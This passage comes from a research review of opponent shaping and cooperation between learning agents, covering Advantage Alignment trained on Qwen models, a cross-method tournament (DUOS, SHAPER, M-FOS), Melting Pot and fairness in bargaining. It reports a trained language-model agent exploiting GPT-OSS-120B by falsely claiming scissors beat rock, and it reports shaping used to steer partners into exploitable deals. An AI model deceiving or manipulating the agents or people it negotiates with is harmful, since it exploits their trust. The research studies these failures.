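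### What shaping preserves, and what it builds

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which adds a shaping term to the same policy-gradient update. The table gives each player's average reward per round when an agent plays a copy of itself. The IPD figure comes from three training runs and the others from eight.

| Game | Greedy pair | Advantage Alignment pair | Best possible |
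|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Bargaining without messages | 82.5 | 109.8 | About 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

The averages include runs with different outcomes. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and in the IPD one run was unstable. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 46.

In Trust-and-Split, the shaping term seems to have created most of the cooperation rather than preserved it from pretraining. When Piche and colleagues ran the method without the part that compares games sharing the same random deal, learning stalled near the starting model's behaviour. The agents earned only 27.0, about the same as greedy players, so there was little cooperation from pretraining to preserve. Pretraining contributed the ability to follow the rules, send a message and make a sensible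 request, which a small network would have had to learn from scratch.

Half of the training games were against saved earlier versions of the agent. Without the shaping term, the agent still became greedy in every run against these opponents, so variety in the training pool was not enough on its own. This doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy vary much less than random memory-one players, and few of them would reward cooperation.

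The finished Advantage Alignment agents also reciprocate. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0. Agents trained on summed rewards, which cooperate unconditionally, did better with their own copies, earning 49.9, but they earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited them somewhat, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

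A harder test is to train a new agent to beat a fixed one. Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025 that they ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to hold the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The same kind of agent also exploited GPT-5 nano in a single run. Newer models, or the same ones with more reasoning, might be harder to fool. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, new learners found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

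Shaping can lead language models to unfair results. Piche and colleagues report that Segura and colleagues (2025) used their ShapeLLM method to show that language-model agents can steer opponents into equilibria where those opponents can be exploited. This matches the results with small networks, where shaping produced extortion or cooperation depending on the opponent.

The evidence for Advantage Alignment in language models comes from one model family. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began giving malformed answers. Better settings might fix this. Simply telling the models to play tit-for-tat worked in the IPD but did not produce robust cooperation in either bargaining game.

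### Does pretraining only import cooperation?

An obvious objection is that if two agents cooperate because someone trained them to, or because people cooperate in the texts they learned from, their behaviour doesn't explain how self-interested learners could discover cooperation.

The objection is right about amTFT's cooperative policy and about language models that cooperate before any further training. It barely applies to PPI, whose practice games contain no bias towards cooperation, and it doesn't apply to the A2C agents if they had no pretraining. It also doesn't account for much of the cooperation in Trust-and-Split, where Advantage Alignment raised cooperation well above its starting level.

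The question matters in practice even though, as people often point out, any agent a company deploys will have been through extensive pretraining. Nobody will release a random network to negotiate for them, so pretrained agents are worth studying, but this is a poor reason to expect them to cooperate. Piche and colleagues started with pretrained agents, and ordinary training made them greedy. A company could leave its model's cooperative habits alone, but another company could then train an agent to exploit them.

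Weis and colleagues give a more specific version of the reply. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, already adapt to what they see within a conversation and have trained on very diverse behaviour. If these two properties produced cooperation in the mixed pool, standard training might produce it in foundation models too. The idea is reasonable, but Weis and colleagues tested only small networks. The pretrained models of Piche and colleagues already had both properties, yet ordinary training made them greedy. That training did not include a pool of varied opponents, some of whom would have rewarded cooperation. A direct test of the idea would be to train language models by ordinary reinforcement learning in such a pool, without telling them whom they face.

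## What each method assumes and how it fares with unfamiliar partners

In most of the experiments so far, one research team trained both agents or chose the learner its agent would face. A deployed agent would also meet agents that other people trained. The impossibility theorem rules out a learner that can cooperate with every willing partner of this kind, so the methods differ in which partners they can handle and what they must know about those partners.

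### What the methods need

The table compares the main methods. "In use" means play against a partner that somebody else may have trained. The lifetime counts are for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and are calculated from the settings in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Lifetimes range from 20 to 100 matches, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much training each method needs.

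| Method | Known about the opponent in training | Known about it in use | Who trains the opponent | Main computing cost | Games tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play Q-learning | Everything, since it is a copy | Its moves | The agent's developer | About 2,000 rounds | IPD |
| LOLA, POLA | Rewards, learning rule, and policy or a model of it | The same, if the agent keeps learning | Anyone | Derivatives through the opponent's update; POLA took 8 hours in the Coin Game | IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coin Game |
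| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Rewards, or an estimate of them | The same, if the agent keeps learning | Anyone in principle, but mostly self-play in experiments | First derivatives only; LOQA took 2 hours in the Coin Game | IPD, Coin Game; Advantage Alignment also in bargaining and InvestESG |
| M-FOS | Policy in matrix games, rewards in the Coin Game | The same | The developer, who restarts it each lifetime | 4.2 million lifetimes | IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coin Game |
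| SHAPER | What the agent observes in play | The same | The developer, who restarts it each lifetime | 10 million lifetimes | The same five, and a grid-world prisoner's dilemma |
| COALA-PG | What the agent observes, and the number of parallel games | What the agent observes | The developer, who restarts it each lifetime | 384,000 lifetimes of 16 parallel games | IPD, CleanUp-lite |
| DUOS | Exact policy, to calculate returns | Its moves | The developer, who restarts it each lifetime | 1 million lifetimes, and at least 1.8 million more to train exploiters | The same five as M-FOS |
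| Mixed pool with PPI | Its moves | Its moves | The developer, who also adds fixed players | 800,000 games of 100 rounds | IPD |
| Best Response Shaping | Rewards and a simulated best reply | Its moves | The developer | A second network that simulates continuations | Short IPD, Coin Game |
| amTFT | Rewards | Rewards | The developer, in self-play | Two self-play runs, then simulations during play | IPD, Coin Game, Pong, bargaining games |

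LOLA and similar methods can learn directly with an unfamiliar partner, but they have to assume something about how it learns. Meta-learners have trained against simulated learners, so they don't need the partner's learning rule, but they depend on the partner behaving enough like the learners they trained with.

A method that needs the partner's rewards may be hard to use between competitors. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out that amTFT needs these rewards during play as well as in training. They also warn that the agents' owners may misreport their preferences, since each could gain by doing so.

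### A tournament across methods

The main test comparing the methods is a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. It covers five games: the IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In the four matrix games, each pair of agents played lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds each. Coin Game lifetimes lasted 16 episodes.

An agent's score in a game is its average reward against the other entrants, excluding copies of itself. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The table shows the four methods that played all five games.

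| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

DUOS has the highest average, but SHAPER beat it in three of the five games. DUOS's lead comes from Chicken, where the rescaling exaggerates small differences. All the entrants averaged between 1.34 and 1.56 per round in that game, so rescaling turned a gap of 0.17 between DUOS and SHAPER into one of 0.8. Without Chicken, SHAPER would lead by 0.88 to 0.81.

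The IPD results are more informative about cooperation with strangers. Agents received 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and DUOS had the best average in the tournament, at 2.18. M-FOS and SHAPER earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, close to the score for mutual defection. The most cooperative pairing among the shaping methods was LOLA with DUOS, which earned 2.76 and 2.58.

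DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight IPD pairings but still came first, because the score is an agent's own reward, not its margin over the opponent. Its best result by far was 3.96 against the naive learner. Without that opponent, DUOS averages 1.93 and LOLA 1.83 (down from 1.96), so DUOS still leads, but by less than half as much.

### Exploiters that meet exploiters

M-FOS and SHAPER ranked near the bottom in Chicken because they had trained only against naive learners. In this version, two drivers who swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. A naive learner facing a driver who always goes straight learns to swerve, since 1 is better than 0. M-FOS and SHAPER therefore learned to go straight and earned about 3.9 per round against naive learners.

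The same behaviour does very badly against another exploiter. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER earned 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. They also had the two lowest scores of all the entrants when paired with copies of themselves, with rescaled scores of 0 for SHAPER and 0.07 for M-FOS, compared with 0.85 for naive learners and 1 for DUOS.

In Stag Hunt, M-FOS and SHAPER had the two highest scores when paired with copies of themselves, because both players do best by hunting together and gain nothing by exploiting each other. Training against naive learners therefore does harm mainly in games where one player's best outcome comes at the other's expense.

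An agent's training opponents also matter more than its design. In the IPD, M-FOS scored 0.005 with copies of itself after training only on naive learners, but 1.028 after training with its curriculum. TheSECOND score is slightly above DUOS's, which set the top of the scale.

DUOS used its IPD rule in Chicken without further training and did not yield to M-FOS. It earned 0.11 per round in that pairing, although swerving would have earned about 1. In a tournament without SHAPER, a version of DUOS trained on Chicken yielded to M-FOS, and its average rose from 1.81 to 2.11. But it dropped from first place to third because M-FOS gained even more from the yielding. A developer interested only in its own agent's reward would prefer the version that yields, unless other agents could learn to exploit it, as a newly trained exploiter did.

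### Missing entrants and unequal terms

The researchers who designed the tournament also designed the winning method. They took some care to treat its rivals fairly, using each one's published settings and setting the pass criteria for most of their reproduction checks before running them. M-FOS did better in their Coin Game than in its original paper. SHAPER averaged 2.97 in the IPD, slightly below its target of 3.15, but they still included it.

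LOQA and Advantage Alignment did not take part in the tournament because they failed the checks in the IPD. LOQA reproduced its published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper, and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. The code for its IPD experiment was not released, so the researchers had to rebuild it, and the failures may come from missing details as well as from the method itself. The tournament therefore leaves out two methods that learned to reciprocate in their original experiments.

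COALA-PG competed only in the IPD, where it came last. The researchers entered only the version trained against naive learners because they could not reproduce COALA-PG's cooperation in a mixed pool. It had trained on much shorter lifetimes than those in the tournament, which may have contributed to its poor result.

The entrants also had different information, which mostly favoured DUOS's rivals. M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's policy after every match, while LOLA and POLA knew both players' payoffs and fitted a model to the opponent's moves. Reciprocator, which adds a reward tied to the opponent's returns, could play 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. DUOS and SHAPER had only their own record of play, except that DUOS also knew its own payoffs and policy. The extra information was not always accurate, since M-FOS received only a memory-one approximation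 of opponents whose policies depend on a longer history.

DUOS's third place in the Coin Game is not evidence for or against shaping, because its learned rule had reduced to an ordinary policy gradient. It still earned 0.23 per step against the tournament's naive learner, which earned −0.22. Both were ordinary learners, so this difference must come from details such as the optimiser or the policy's inputs. Such details could also explain some of the gaps between the other methods in that game.

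### Self-play variants and training against exploiters

A version of DUOS trained only in self-play scored about as well as M-FOS trained by its curriculum when each played with its training partners or copies of itself, but the two had very different amounts of training.

| | DUOS, self-play only | M-FOS with curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play lifetimes, IPD | 256,000 | About 2.8 million |
| Rescaled score, IPD | 1.019 | 1.028 |
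| Self-play lifetimes, Coin Game | 243,200 | About 900 |
| Reward per step, Coin Game | 0.075 | 0.073 |

M-FOS had about 11 times as much self-play as DUOS in the IPD, and DUOS had about 270 times as much as M-FOS in the Coin Game, so the table doesn't show which method learns faster. M-FOS's Coin Game figure also averages three runs, two of which earned about 0.12 per step while the third lost slightly, so M-FOS did better than DUOS when its training worked.

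The researchers measured the effect of training against exploiters by training a new agent to beat a fixed version of the DUOS rule and comparing its reward with that of a reference strategy. With training against exploiters, the gap in matching pennies fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS beat all six opponents instead of three.

In the IPD, the gap fell only from 0.106 to 0.078 and the average tournament score rose from 2.16 to 2.18. Both changes could be due to chance. The later version had also trained for longer and against more fixed strategies, so the exploiters may not account for all of the improvement, even in matching pennies.

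### Strangers in larger groups

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of tests built to measure how agents do with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot has 21 game worlds, most with about eight players, and more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can train in a world without limit, but never with the background players they meet in the tests.

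In "resident" scenarios, the agents under test outnumber the background players, which shows whether a few strangers can disrupt the group. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and have to fit in with the background players' habits. A "universalization" scenario uses only copies of one agent, which reveals whether that agent relies on others to do a different job.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training each agent either on its own reward or on the group's average reward. The agents trained on the group's reward, called prosocial agents, did worse overall. In the Melting Pot versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, for example, two of the three algorithms reached similar training scores with either kind of reward, but the prosocial agents did much worse with strangers. The researchers attribute this to the prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate,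 which let defectors exploit them.

Clean Up, a larger game related to CleanUp-lite, was an exception. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play, because selfish agents didn't learn to clean the river. Sharing rewards can therefore help agents discover cooperation but leave them unprepared for partners who don't cooperate.

The 2021 Melting Pot tests included none of the opponent-shaping methods, and neither the agents nor the background players learned during a test. The tests therefore measure how well trained policies cope with unfamiliar players, but not what happens when agents keep learning after they meet.

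### When there is more than one way to cooperate

The IPD makes cooperation with strangers look easier than it often is, because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are good for both players, but they disagree about which is best. Stastny and colleagues' simplest example is an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones.

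| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to defect. But the best outcome depends on which reasonable standard of fairness is used. Bach gives the highest total payoff, while Stravinsky gives the most to the worse-off player. Splitting the time equally between the two concerts gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best by all three standards.

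*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the results for LOLA and amTFT in this game. LOLA agents averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners. When agents from separate runs were paired, they averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much in total, because different runs had settled on different outcomes. In the IPD, by contrast, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated with each other.

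The designer of an amTFT agent chooses its standard of fairness in advance. Agents that maximised total reward earned 3.87 and 0.97 with partners from other runs, and agents that penalised inequality earned 2 each. When the two agents used different standards, both earned 0, because each had a workable plan for cooperating but did not follow the other's.

This differs from the incompatible conventions that form in self-play, where the players are usually indifferent to which convention they use. Here each player prefers the convention that benefits it more, and an agent may even mistake the disagreement for defection. In a Coin Game with similar unequal outcomes, amTFT agents punished partners only for following a different standard of fairness.

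Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept more than one standard. When such an agent notices that its partner is following another standard it accepts, it picks a new one at random and tries again. In their experiments with Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only if the two agents had no accepted standard in common.

But flexibility has a drawback. The draft also tests a version in which the agents first announce which standards they accept, then choose at random among those they share. The average payoffs are below, with player 1's first.

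| | Player 2 accepts only its favourite | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only its favourite | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing whether to be flexible is like playing Chicken, because a player does better by insisting on its favourite outcome when the other is flexible and by giving in when the other insists. Stubborn strangers can therefore exploit an agent that is flexible enough to work with many strangers. The same trade-off appeared when two versions of DUOS played Chicken, where the version that yielded earned more but was much easier to exploit.

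### Choosing a learning algorithm as a game

How well a learning algorithm does depends on which algorithms the other agents use, so choosing one is a strategic decision. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché, treats this choice as a game between the people who deploy the agents. Each person submits a learning algorithm, the algorithms play each other, and each person's payoff is their agent's long-run average reward.

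A pair of learning algorithms, each chosen by a different owner, is a learning equilibrium if neither owner could gain by switching to another algorithm. This is a stronger requirement than learning to play a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. Two algorithms might always learn tit-for-tat against each other, yet one owner might still gain by switching to an algorithm that exploits how the other algorithm learns.

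Clifton and Riché construct such an equilibrium in which the agents also cooperate. Both agents learn to maximise an agreed measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of rewards. If one departs from this plan, the other punishes it for a limited time and then resumes cooperating. Clifton and Riché prove that neither owner gains by departing if each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. The proof also assumes that early mistakes have no permanent effect on the environment.

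In practice an agent can usually see only its partner's moves. L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat") therefore uses those moves to judge whether the partner is following a cooperative learning algorithm or some other policy. It repeatedly resamples recent moves and punishes the partner if some other policy explains them clearly better. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, L-TFT agents learned to cooperate with each other, but when one was paired with a naive learner, both ended up defecting.

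In the Coin Game, L-TFT agents paired with each other learned to take only their own coins. Against a naive learner, they made defection unprofitable but earned very low rewards themselves. Their punishment policy minimises the partner's reward without regard to their own. An owner who saw these low rewards might switch off the punishment, and a partner that expected this would have less reason to cooperate.

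The test also needed careful tuning because L-TFT, like the grim-trigger agents of Lerer and Peysakhovich, could mistake a harmless detour for defection. The researchers dealt with this by encouraging the agents to keep their choices somewhat random.

The tournament scores allow a limited check of whether DUOS is a learning equilibrium. In the IPD, a second DUOS earned 2.93 against DUOS, more than any other entrant, and LOLA came next with 2.76. No entrant did better against DUOS than a second DUOS in Chicken, Stag Hunt or matching pennies either. In these matrix games, an owner choosing only among these methods would therefore have no reason to replace one of two DUOS agents. In the Coin Game, however, the owner would gain by switching to SHAPER, which earned 0.127 per step against DUOS, compared with 0.014 for a second DUOS.

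This partly answers the objection that DUOS learned to cooperate with copies through a shared reward, because self-interested owners could still have good reason to keep using the rule that training found. However, the check covers only a handful of alternatives, and an algorithm built to exploit DUOS might do better than any of them.

### Who pays for shaping

Any method that can teach a partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. People often reply that the partner may still gain, as it does when it cooperates with an extorter whose strategy is fixed.

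The tournament supports this reply for some methods. Mutual defection gave a payoff of 1 per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the naive learner's average payoff depended greatly on its opponent.

| Opponent in the IPD | Opponent's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
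| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |

LOLA's partner did nearly as well as LOLA itself, but DUOS's partner did worse than it would have under mutual defection. DUOS's partner earned more, 1.15, when DUOS played its final policy unchanged from the start, so it would have been better off with an opponent that never encouraged it to cooperate.

The reply depends on the shaper continuing to reward cooperation, as a fixed extorter does. DUOS changes its policy over time, and the learner keeps cooperating after cooperation no longer benefits it because the learner's updates lag behind those changes.

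In Chicken, shaping left naive learners much worse off than they would have been among themselves. They averaged about 0.98 per round against M-FOS or SHAPER, whereas the rescaled scores imply at least 2.4 against their own copies. In the IPD, naive learners do badly among themselves because they end up defecting, so a shaper can exploit them and still leave them better off. They get no such gain in games where they would have done well without a shaper.

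The owner of an exploited learner may replace it. Switching from the naive learner to LOLA would raise the owner's reward against DUOS from 0.90 to 2.76 and reduce DUOS's reward from 3.96 to 2.58. A shaper can reliably earn the higher reward only against learners whose owners don't notice the loss or can't change the algorithm.
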